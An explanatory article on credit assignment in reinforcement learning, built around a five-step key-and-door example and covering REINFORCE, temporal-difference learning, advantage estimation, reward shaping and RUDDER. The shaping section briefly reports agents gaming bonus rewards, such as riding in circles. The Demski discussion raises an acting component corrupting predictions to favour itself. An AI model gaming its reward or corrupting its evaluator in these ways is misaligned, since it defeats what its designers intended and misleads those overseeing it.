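# Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning: How a Reward Is Attributed to Earlier States, Thoughts and Actions

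## What is the credit-assignment problem?

The credit-assignment problem is the problem of working out which earlier decisions deserve credit or blame for a later result. A chess player who wins after forty moves cannot tell from the win alone which moves mattered, and some may have been mistakes that the opponent failed to punish. Any learner that improves through feedback on results faces this difficulty. It arises in animal brains, where dopamine can signal a reward some seconds after the behaviour that earned it, and in the training of language models, where a single mark for the final answer may be the only feedback on a long chain of reasoning.

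Reinforcement learning is the field that studies the problem most directly. It is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent is in some *state* (the current situation) and chooses an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, a single number, and moves to the next state. The reward measures how well things went at that step but doesn't indicate what the agent should have done instead. In supervised learning, by contrast, a trainer supplies the correct answer for every example. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one complete attempt. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state.

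An agent that chased only the next reward would do badly at most tasks, so the usual objective is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the attempt:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. All rewards count equally when $\gamma = 1$, but when $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one.

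The *value* of a state, written $v(s)$, is the return that the agent can expect from that state under its current policy, "expect" meaning the average over many attempts. The value of an action, $q(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Subtracting one from the other gives the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state:

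$$A(s,a) = q(s,a) - v(s)$$

### Minsky's question

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, stated the problem in its classic form in 1961. A program that plays chess or checkers has a clear criterion of success, since it wins or loses. But "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions", he observed, and *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) takes this as its starting point. Minsky asked how a learner could divide the credit among those decisions. Giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit would work only if they contributed more or less independently, and he thought that machines built that way could solve few interesting problems.

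Minsky cited the failure of an early program that tried to learn to write very short computer programs by strengthening each instruction that had appeared in a successful one. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. He argued that an instruction is useful only together with certain others, so the success of a whole program is poor evidence about any single line of it.

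Minsky's "internal decisions" cover both temporal and structural credit assignment, which later writers separate. *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* (Tavakoli, 2021) defines *temporal* credit assignment as tracing outcomes to the actions in a sequence that could have contributed to them. *Structural* credit assignment concerns the parts inside the learner that could have been involved in producing an action. If a neural network with a million connections plays the forty-move game, the temporal problem is to find the move that won, and the structural problem is to find the connections that produced that move. For neural networks, the standard structural tool is backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each connection would alter the result.

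The temporal problem became its own research subject and gave Sutton's 1984 dissertation its title, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. Pignatelli and colleagues leave structural credit out of their survey, and much of the reinforcement learning literature also uses "credit assignment" to mean the temporal kind. A working agent needs both kinds, because after it establishes that a move deserves credit, it still has to change internally to make that move more likely.

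### The key task

An example with five steps is small enough to work out by hand.

| Step | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent takes a key or leaves it, with probability one half each | 0 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | The agent comes across apples; nothing it does affects what they pay | 0 or 2 at each step, with equal chance |
| 5 | The agent reaches a door | 10 if it has the key, 0 if not |

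The agent can see which step it is at and whether it holds the key. There is no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$.

The apples give an average reward of 1 per step, or 3 in total. An attempt with the key therefore has an expected return of 13, and an attempt without it has an expected return of 3. Since the agent takes the key half the time, the value of the starting state is 8. Taking the key has an advantage of 13 − 8 = +5, and leaving it has an advantage of 3 − 8 = −5. Credit assignment is difficult because the agent starts out knowing none of these numbers and sees only single attempts. In one attempt, it might take the key, get 2, 0 and 2 from the apples, and then receive 10 at the end. In another, it might leave the key, get 2, 2 and 0 from the apples, and receive nothing at the end.

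The task above is a small version of Key-to-Door, a family of test environments that goes back to *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018). The closest version is in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021). The agent first has 15 steps to find a key in a five-by-five grid, but gets no reward for finding it. It then spends 90 steps among apples that give noisy rewards. Finally, it has 15 steps in a small room with a door that gives a reward of 10 if the agent has the key.

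Lengthening the task makes it hard for real algorithms. In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021), the middle phase lasts 60 steps and the door gives a reward of 5. IMPALA, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, easily learned to collect the apples but did not learn to take the key consistently.

### Why the problem is hard

Delay is the most obvious obstacle. In the key task, four steps separate the choice from its payoff, and in the grid versions the gap runs to dozens. Every additional step adds another action that might have been responsible. Most algorithms, as Pignatelli and colleagues point out, give the most credit to whatever the agent did shortly before the reward. In the key task, that means favouring the agent's behaviour among the apples at step 4, which had no bearing on the door. In the grid versions, the agent must also walk to the door and open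 it. Picking up the key earns it nothing until it has learned to use the door, which is worthless unless the agent arrives with the key.

Rare rewards are a separate problem from delayed rewards, although the literature often conflates them. Suppose a lock opens after ten correct left-or-right turns. The reward comes immediately after the tenth turn, but an agent turning at random succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. The other 1,023 all return zero, so they give the agent no basis for ranking one turn above another.

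Then there is noise from rewards that have nothing to do with the action in question. The apples in the key task add anything from 0 to 6 to the return. That is too little to mislead anyone, since a return of 10 or more always means that the agent had the key. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a much harsher version. Ten apples are worth either 1 each or 10 each, so they bring in 10 or 100, while the key and door together add only 1. Take an agent that collects every apple and never bothers with the key. Its average return is 55, and a learner that judges single attempts against that average gets the following estimates:

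| | Valuable apples | Cheap apples |
|---|---|---|
| Agent took the key and opened the door | +46 | −44 |
| Agent did neither | +45 | −45 |

Picking up the key changes the estimate by 1, compared with 90 for luck. Averaging would eventually reveal the difference, but the learner would need about 16,000 attempts with the key and as many without it to reduce the sampling error to even half the size of the effect. According to the paper, such an agent never starts picking up the key.

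Several routes may also lead to the same result. Suppose the key task has a spare key at step 3, which an agent without a key picks up half the time. Leaving the first key then brings an expected return of 8 instead of 3, so the advantage of taking it drops from 5 to 2.5. If the agent always picks up the spare, the advantage is zero, even though a key still opens the door. Pignatelli and colleagues call this dilution of credit. It does little harm to performance, because a task with many good routes is easy to succeed at. But it makes credit harder to estimate, because common algorithms stop exploring once they have found a few of the routes, and an accurate advantage depends on accurate estimates of the alternatives.

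Finally, many actions have no effect on the reward. In the key task, the agent makes the same kinds of moves at steps 2 to 4 in successful and failed attempts. If it happened to step left at step 3 in most of its successes, stepping left would often precede a reward of 10. Only a comparison with similar attempts in which it stepped right can show that the move made no difference.

### What "credit" measures

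Researchers have not settled on exactly what a learner should estimate when it assigns credit. Pignatelli and colleagues collected descriptions of the problem from earlier papers and found that they agree in words but differ mathematically. They propose treating credit as the *influence* of an action on an outcome. Formally, they describe a function that takes a context (such as the current state), an action and a goal, and returns a measure of influence. The credit-assignment problem is then to learn to approximate such a function from experience. They deliberately leave open which function to use, and tabulate nine candidates from the literature.

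The key task is simple enough to compare some of these measures directly.

| Measure | What it compares | Taking the key | Leaving the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | Nothing; it is the expected return itself | 13 | 3 |
| Advantage | The action with the policy's average | +5 | −5 |
| Difference between actions (the "action gap") | The action with its alternative | +10 | −10 |
| Distributional advantage | The spread of likely returns before and after one learns which action the agent took | 1 bit | 1 bit |

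Unlike the other measures, the distributional advantage is the same for both actions, because it measures only how much information the choice gives about the return, and either choice settles whether the return will be high or low. It has no sign, so an agent cannot use it alone to decide which action to take more often. Pignatelli and colleagues add that it is purely theoretical, with no experiments to support it.

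The gap between 5 and 10 matters more. The door gives a reward of 10 because of the key, so in one natural sense the key made a difference of 10. The advantage is 5 because it compares taking the key with what the agent does on average, and the agent already takes the key half the time. If the agent takes the key with probability $p$, the value of the starting state is $3 + 10p$ and the advantage of taking the key is $10(1-p)$. This is 5 at $p = 0.5$, 1 at $p = 0.9$, and zero for an agent that always takes the key. The difference in value between taking the key and leaving it is 10 for every $p$.

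For an expert agent, the action its success depends on thus has an advantage of zero. This is sensible for training, because there is nothing left to improve, but it would be badly misleading as an explanation of why the agent got its reward. People who ask which action "deserves the credit" may be asking what training should improve or why the agent got its reward, and each question needs a different number.

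Both measures are at least comparative, unlike raw reward. In one task variant from *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, for example, the agent scores −20 if it fails to collect the goal object behind the door, −10 if it collects the object after touching a blue key, and −1 if it does so after touching a red key. Touching the red key is the agent's best option, yet a negative reward always follows it.

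Advantages and action gaps are averages, but one can also ask what would have happened on a particular attempt had the agent acted differently. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a planet whose three suns bring lethal heat and cold at unpredictable times. Someone who sheltered a day late and barely survived wants to know whether sheltering earlier would have helped, given how the suns actually moved. This *counterfactual* comparison changes the action but keeps the chance events the same. In the key task it gives exactly 10 on every attempt, because the same apples appear on both sides of the subtraction and cancel out.

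Pignatelli and colleagues describe a trade-off between how closely a measure of credit reflects cause and effect and how easy it is to learn. Knowledge of causes is reliable and still holds when the task changes, but it is notoriously hard to extract from experience alone. Action values are much easier to learn because they record which returns tend to follow which actions, but this also makes them more likely to be wrong when the environment changes. In practice, most algorithms use action values or advantages, which are good enough for choosing actions.

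### Exploration and memory

An agent can fail the key-and-door task for reasons unrelated to credit assignment. Credit assignment is most often confused with *exploration*, which means finding useful experiences. Tavakoli treats discovering experiences and making use of them as the two basic problems of reinforcement learning. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with the key and the door. Exploration produces the first success, by chance, and credit assignment is how the agent learns from that success once it is on record.

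The key task needs no exploration, because the agent takes the key in half of all attempts. Suppose instead that it took the key only once in a thousand attempts on average. More than a third of runs of a thousand attempts would then contain no example of it, and no method of assigning credit can learn from a success that never occurred. But finding a success is often not enough. Pignatelli and colleagues cite several studies in which common algorithms struggled to learn from a handful of isolated successes, and others in which replaying the successes more often during training helped a great deal. This suggests a failure of credit assignment, since the agent already had the useful experience. They consider it an open question how small a share of successes a method can learn from, and think this could be a good way to compare methods.

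Credit assignment is also confused with *memory*, the ability to retain what one saw earlier. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) measures both abilities in steps. Memory length is, roughly, how far back an agent's record must reach for it to predict the next reward and observation. Credit assignment length is the number of future steps over which one must add up the rewards before the best action starts to beat the others. In the key task, the expected running total is the same for the first four steps (0, 1, 2, 3) whether the agent takes the key or leaves it. At the fifth step the total is 13 with the key and 3 without it, so the credit assignment length is 5, the full length of the task. The task requires little memory because the agent can see whether it is holding the key. Many published versions hide that information and so test both abilities at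 once.

Ni and colleagues built two mazes to separate memory from credit assignment. Each is a long corridor with a fork at the end, and only one branch holds the goal. In the passive maze, the agent sees at the start which branch is correct and has to remember it while walking down the corridor. It gets an immediate penalty for any wrong move, so the credit assignment length is 1. In the active maze, the information is one step to the left of the start. The agent must begin by stepping away from the corridor, and the reward for that step comes only at the end.

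The researchers trained agents built on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and on the LSTM, an older design that reads its input one item at a time. Transformer agents solved the passive maze at lengths up to 1,500 steps, while LSTM agents began to falter at 250. In the active maze, both kinds failed at 250 steps. The transformer agents could remember for that long and did reach the fork, so neither memory nor exploration explains their failure. A pixel-based Key-to-Door task showed a similar pattern. Using transformers and adding layers both helped at moderate lengths of around 100 steps, but not over the longer gaps.

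These were small networks trained from scratch with standard algorithms, so 250 steps is not a fixed limit on what transformers can do. The comparison between the two mazes is more informative because it shows that a network that could remember a fact for 1,500 steps still did not learn, across a delay of 250 steps, that it should go and collect the fact.

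## How do standard algorithms pass a reward back to earlier actions?

In the key task, the agent collects its reward of 10 at the door, four steps after the choice that earned it. An algorithm can connect the reward to that choice by waiting until the attempt is over and crediting every action with the whole return, or by learning to predict the return and giving credit whenever the prediction rises. Most methods in use combine these approaches.

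### REINFORCE

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the whole-return approach in general form and named it REINFORCE. At the end of an attempt, every adjustable parameter $\theta$ in the policy changes by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(G - b)\sum_{t}\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $G$ is the return from the whole attempt and $\alpha$ is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each change. The *baseline* $b$ is usually an estimate of the return the agent normally gets. The derivative measures how much a small increase in $\theta$ would raise the log-probability of the action the agent took at step $t$. The update makes the actions in that attempt more likely if the return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

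In the key task, suppose that $\theta$ controls only the first choice, through the logistic function $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The derivative is then $1-p$ when the agent takes the key and $-p$ when it leaves it, which comes to +0.5 and −0.5 for an agent that takes the key half the time. The natural baseline is 8, the value of the starting state. For the two sample attempts described earlier, the changes are:

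| Attempt | Return | Change in θ with a baseline of 8 | Change in θ with no baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key; apples pay 2, 0, 2 | 14 | +3α | +7α |
| Leaves the key; apples pay 2, 2, 0 | 4 | +2α | −2α |

Both attempts push the agent towards taking the key when the baseline is used, but without it the second attempt pushes the agent away from the key, because a return of 4 still reinforces the action taken. The average update over many attempts is +2.5α either way, which is α times the true slope of the expected return. Williams proved that the average update follows this slope for any baseline that doesn't depend on the current action. This is because the derivative averages to zero (it is +0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half), so a constant baseline multiplied by it also averages to zero. The baseline reduces the standard deviation of the update from about 4.1α to about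 0.9α.

The credit for the key, $G - b$, therefore averages 5, which is its true advantage. The apples add noise with a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7. The noise is larger for irrelevant actions. If the agent steps left at step 3, that move gets the same credit as the key in that episode, because REINFORCE works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times", as Williams puts it. Across episodes, the credit for stepping left averages zero, but its standard deviation is 5.3 because it depends on whether the agent had the key. The standard deviation falls to 1.4 if we count only the rewards that come after an action and let the baseline depend on the state.

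Neither refinement removes the apple noise from the key's credit, and that noise grows with delay. With 100 apple steps instead of three, its standard deviation would be 10, twice the signal. Williams found REINFORCE generally very slow even when it succeeded, especially the version for delayed rewards. REINFORCE can also settle on the wrong action. In the simplest two-action version, the learner always ends up committed to one action, and there is always some chance that it is the worse one, even though the average update favours the better one.

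REINFORCE also addresses the structural problem, though crudely. In Williams's networks, every unit receives the same reward signal and correlates it with random variations in its own output, without using any information about how the units are connected. Williams showed that backpropagation can assign credit wherever the network contains no randomness, so a network with random outputs and deterministic hidden layers needs the correlation method only at its outputs.

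### One-step temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning doesn't have to wait for the end of the attempt. The agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the value of each state. After each step, it computes a *prediction error* and corrects the estimate for the state it has just left:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Sutton worked on temporal-difference methods in his 1984 dissertation and gave them their first formal theory in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988). The paper traces the idea back to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. Its example is a forecaster who predicts Saturday's weather every day of the week. If Monday's forecast is a 50 per cent chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's is 75 per cent, the forecaster can already raise the estimate for days like Monday, without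 waiting for Saturday.

Suppose the agent in the key task has accurate values. Taking the key moves it from a state worth 8 to one worth 13, so the prediction error is +5 immediately and in every attempt. Each apple step produces an error of +1 or −1. The error at the door is zero because an agent with the key fully expects the reward of 10. Pignatelli and colleagues say that values turn a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present. An *actor-critic* method uses this signal by replacing $G - b$ in REINFORCE with the prediction error. The "actor" is the policy, and the "critic" is the set of value estimates.

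Learning from a prediction can give a better estimate than learning from the actual result. Sutton gives the example of a player who reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there to one that loses 90 per cent of the time, and then wins anyway. Learning from the result alone would mark the unfamiliar position as a winning one. Temporal-difference learning correctly marks it as bad because it led to a position that usually loses.

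The agent must first learn the values, however, and one-step learning is slow to do this. Leave out the apples, start all values at zero, set $\alpha = 0.5$ and let the agent take the key in every attempt. The estimates then develop as follows:

| After attempt | Taking the key (step 1) | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
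| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.63 | 3.13 | 6.88 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.88 | 5 | 8.13 | 9.69 |

The reward moves back one step per attempt, so the key first gets credit in the fifth attempt, when its estimate is only 0.31 out of an eventual 10. The estimate reaches 5 after nine attempts and passes 9 after fourteen. Updating the steps in reverse order would carry some credit to the key in the first attempt. Sutton suggested this for learning from stored data, but an agent can't do it while the attempt is in progress.

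A worse failure occurs when the states leave out important information. Suppose the agent can't see whether it is holding the key and doesn't remember taking it. Step 2 then looks the same whether it took the key or not, and its estimated value is 8 in both cases. The prediction error for taking the key is 8 − 8 = 0, however long the agent trains. REINFORCE would still credit taking the key with 5, because it doesn't use value estimates for the intermediate states.

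### Eligibility traces

An *eligibility trace* lets a single prediction error change the values of many earlier states. (Neuroscientists use the same term for a fading record at brain synapses.) In the simplest case, where the agent stores a separate value for every state, each state has a trace $e(s)$ that rises by 1 when the agent visits it and then fades at every step by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$:

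$$e_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s) + \mathbf{1}[s = s_t], \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t(s) \ \text{ for every } s$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[s = s_t]$ equals 1 for the current state and 0 for all others. Sutton named this algorithm TD(λ), after the parameter $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ it is one-step learning. He proved that at $\lambda = 1$ and without discounting, it makes the same total changes as comparing every prediction with the final result, at least when predictions are weighted sums of the inputs. But it spreads the computation over the attempt and needs much less memory than making those comparisons directly.

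If the key task is run again with $\lambda = 0.9$ and the other conditions in the table unchanged, no values change in the first attempt until the door, where the prediction error is 10. By then, the trace for step 1 has faded to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the value of taking the key rises by 0.5 × 10 × 0.66, or about 3.3. One-step learning took five attempts to raise it by a tenth of that.

Carrying more credit back can make predictions worse. Sutton tested this on a random walk along five positions, where the learner had to predict the chance that a walk from each position would leave at the right-hand end. He built 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learner went over the same ten walks until its predictions settled, the error was lowest at $\lambda = 0$ and highest at $\lambda = 1$. A learner with $\lambda = 1$ relies entirely on final results. It fits the results of those ten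 walks as closely as possible, including their chance variation, and so predicts new walks less well. When the learner saw each walk only once, the best setting was near 0.3, because $\lambda = 0$ passed information back too slowly. The error was again highest at $\lambda = 1$.

### Generalized advantage estimation

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, applied the same weighting to the policy update. Their estimate of an action's advantage adds up the current and all later prediction errors, with later ones counting for less:

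$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$, this is the one-step prediction error. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel out and leave the observed discounted return minus $V(s_t)$, as in REINFORCE with a state-dependent baseline. The key task, with the apples back in and the agent taking the key half the time, shows what lies between:

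| λ | Credit for the key, accurate values | Credit for the key, if the agent can't tell whether it has it | Apple noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.7 |

This is the trade-off between *variance* and *bias*. Variance is scatter around the right answer, and more attempts average it away. Bias is a consistent error, so an agent that averages 3.3 where it should get 5 will still average 3.3 after a million attempts. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful because it can lead an algorithm to a poor solution even with unlimited data. If the value estimates are right, as in the second column, a low $\lambda$ removes the noise without adding bias.

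In practice, value estimates are partly right. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk and to stand up, and balanced a pole on a cart as a simpler test. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and purely one-step estimates were too biased to be useful. For standing up, however, $\lambda = 0.96$ and $\lambda = 1$ did about equally well. The two-legged robot learned a stable running gait from about six days' worth of simulated experience. The estimator later became a common part of PPO, an algorithm used to train language models.

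These settings suit tasks in which actions have fairly quick effects. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, each step of delay multiplies the credit by about 0.94. In the grid version of the key task, where 90 apple steps separate the key from the door, at most 0.4 per cent of the door's prediction error (0.04 out of 10) reaches the key directly. The rest has to come through the value estimates, and until those reflect the key's importance, picking it up gets almost no credit.

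### Moving the reward earlier

A designer who knows that the key matters could reward the agent for picking it up, but the agent may then pursue the bonus instead of the task. If it could put the key down and pick it up again for a bonus of 10 each time, it would get more reward from repeating this than from opening the door. In a well-known case, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal got a bonus for progress towards it and learned to ride in circles.

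Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state, and adds the change in potential to every reward:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a whole attempt, almost all the added terms cancel. With $\gamma = 1$ and five steps, they are

$$[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_{\text{end}})-\Phi(s_5)] = \Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

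Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the two cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains, and nothing the agent does from $s_1$ onwards can change it. The same cancellation works with discounting. The value of every action in a state therefore falls by the same amount, so the advantages and the best policy stay the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, only bonuses of this form guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

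For the key task, let the potential be 10 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Taking the key now gives a reward of 10 immediately, and opening the door gives 10 − 10 = 0. The expected return with the key is still 13, but the agent no longer has to wait for the reward. Putting the key down would give a reward of −10, so the agent gains nothing by picking it up repeatedly.

The best potential is the value function. Schulman and colleagues point out that with $\Phi = V$, the shaped reward is the prediction error, and an action's full effect shows up immediately. But a designer who could write down the value function would already have solved the credit-assignment problem. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner given a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as a learner that gets no bonus but starts with action values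 set from the potential. The bonus therefore amounts to a good first guess at the action values. How much it helps depends on the task. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot learning to run, the bonus sped up learning only marginally but made training less sensitive to its scale.

### Learning values over long horizons

Because so much depends on the value estimates, they need to stay accurate over thousands of steps. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without exploring. They used four difficult simulated robot tasks, including rearranging cubes and steering a humanoid through a giant maze, with up to a billion recorded steps for each, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of four standard methods solved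 all four tasks, and all failed completely on the hardest cube task. Success rates often levelled off far below 100 per cent as the data grew. Enlarging one method's networks 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but didn't solve them.

To isolate the cause, the researchers built a simulated combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 states in a row. Each state has two actions. The correct one moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. The recorded data covered all states and actions evenly, so exploration could not be the difficulty. The researchers then compared two versions of DQN, a standard method that trains a neural network to predict action values. One learned from the next reward plus the estimated value one step later, and the other from the sum of the next 64 rewards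 plus the estimated value after them.

The one-step version deteriorated faster than the 64-step version as the lock grew longer. Both matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the end. This is what one would expect if each value, being copied from the next, inherits its error and adds another. For illustration, suppose each copy adds an error of 0.05. Over 4,096 steps, the one-step version would be wrong by about 205 at the start of the lock, while the 64-step version, which needs only 64 copies, would be wrong by 3.2. Larger networks and lower learning rates did little to help. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some untried setting might work, but argue that a method that needs so much computation and tuning still scales poorly.

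On the robot tasks, longer sums of rewards improved results substantially in many cases. Splitting the policy in two, with one part choosing intermediate goals and the other choosing the actions to reach them, helped on a different set of tasks. SHARSA, a method that combines both ideas, was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master them all. With longer sums, however, a mistake the recorded agent made 30 steps after a good action counts against that action, so the approach assumes that the recordings are close to optimal over short stretches.

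Shortening the horizon can also discard information that the agent needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training on fixed-length segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data in simple environments without randomness. In the key task, an objective that covered only the steps before the door would rank taking the key and leaving it equally. Park and colleagues' method avoids this problem by adding an estimated value at the end of each segment, so it still depends on that estimate, though less often.

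### Does assigning credit require a model?

Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment theory, argued in 2019 that a learner can't assign credit without some model of what affects what. Someone who predicts the weather and then observes it knows which way to correct the prediction, but someone who acts and gets a reward can't tell whether another action would have done better, so they don't know which way to change. Demski called this the "gradient gap". For example, a company that sees its overall profit can't tell whom to promote without some understanding of what drives that profit.

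On this view, even "model-free" methods contain a model of sorts. A value function is one, because it predicts how well things will go. Dividing experience into separate attempts also assumes that a reward belongs only to the actions in its own attempt. Demski concluded that a learner seems to need two levels, a predictive part that learns from observation and an acting part that learns from the first part's predictions. He found this unsatisfying, partly because the predictive part would need protection from the acting part, which might otherwise corrupt the predictions to make its own choices look good. He cited an early system in which rules passed credit to the rules that had activated them, and parasitic rules accumulated credit by activating useful ones without contributing anything.

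In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that REINFORCE learns on a single level and works reasonably well, and that critics and other additions only let it learn from fewer attempts. Demski objected that REINFORCE relies on separate attempts, so it would never learn anything in a life that was one endless attempt. Shah answered that one could drop that assumption by crediting every action so far whenever a reward arrived, with less credit for older actions.

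Demski first saw this as a fixed and rather bad model that assumes actions matter more the closer they are to the reward. He later came to think that the learner's mistakes should average out, because it punishes actions that merely happen to precede something bad but also rewards them when they happen to precede something good. The fading credit is then better understood as discounting, which expresses how much the learner cares about distant rewards. He accepted REINFORCE as a plausible counterexample that solves credit assignment without restrictive assumptions about the world, and he revised the essay to discuss such methods.

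The key task supports the concession. REINFORCE gives the key an average credit of 5 and a step to the left an average credit of 0, without estimating what either does. It needs only the probability with which it chose each action. Instead of using a model to predict what would happen if the agent chose differently, it relies on other attempts in which the agent did. Demski still had reservations about this reliance on repetition. The errors average out only if the learner returns to similar situations many times, and he doubted that real life repeats itself often enough for that to happen in a useful amount of time.

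## How can an algorithm tell an action that caused a reward from one that merely came before it?

Most standard algorithms assign credit by closeness in time, without checking whether an action had anything to do with the reward. In 2023, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, made this explicit by rewriting REINFORCE with discounting as a sum over rewards:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_t r_t \sum_{k \le t} \gamma^{\,t-k}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\ln\pi(a_k \mid s_k)$$

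With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward of 10 at the door in the key task gives a credit of 6.6 to taking the key and 9 to whatever the agent did among the apples at step 4. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) describes the underlying flaw that every action before an outcome gets credit for it.

The methods below replace the factor $\gamma^{t-k}$ with some estimate of what the action contributed.

### Changes in the predicted return

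Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, trained an LSTM to predict the total return of an attempt at every step, from everything that had happened so far. Their algorithm then removes the original rewards and pays the agent the change in the prediction:

$$r'_t = g(\text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t) - g(\text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t-1)$$

For a perfect predictor $g$, the two sample attempts at the key task look like this:

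| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key: predicted return | 8 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| New reward | | +5 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Leaves the key: predicted return | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| New reward | | −5 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The prediction jumps when the agent takes the key and stays the same at the door, because it already includes the reward of 10. These changes in prediction, which serve as the new rewards, equal the prediction errors of temporal-difference learning with accurate values. RUDDER learns them differently, by training an LSTM on whole finished attempts with ordinary supervised learning. The LSTM can connect the key to the final return directly, rather than passing information about the door's reward back one step per attempt.

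A network can predict the return correctly and still credit the wrong step. In the key task, the agent can see at the door whether it has the key, so a network could predict the return from the last state alone and ignore step 1. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". They prevent it by giving the network the differences between consecutive steps, in which the key appears only when the agent takes it. They also prefer an LSTM to a network without memory because an LSTM's prediction tends to stay the same unless it stores something new. A network without memory makes a new prediction from every state, each with a slightly different error, and the differences between these errors become false rewards.

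False rewards don't change which policy is best, because at the end of the attempt the algorithm adds a correction that brings the total back to the true return. If the prediction wrongly rises by 3 when the agent steps left, the agent gets 3 too much at that step and loses it later. But the fastest version of RUDDER uses only the immediate new reward, since with a perfect predictor the expected later rewards would be zero. In this example, that version would learn to step left until the predictor improved. Slower versions also estimate the later rewards, so they account for the correction.

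The researchers tested RUDDER on small tasks designed to be hard for competing methods. In one, the agent should walk to a bomb and defuse it, which earns 1,000 at the end of the attempt with probability one half. The agent receives a small penalty for each step towards the bomb and a small reward for each step away. RUDDER reached 90 per cent of the best possible return sooner than temporal-difference learning, whole-return averaging and tree search at every delay tested, and its lead seemed to grow exponentially with the delay.

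The Atari results were more modest. PPO with RUDDER learned faster on average than PPO alone in 32 of 52 games and ended with the higher score in 29, though chance alone would often produce a split of 29 to 23. The clear gains came in four games chosen for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, where RUDDER assigned reward to the moves that steered the ball. The researchers warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards are prompt, and that LSTMs struggle with very long sequences.

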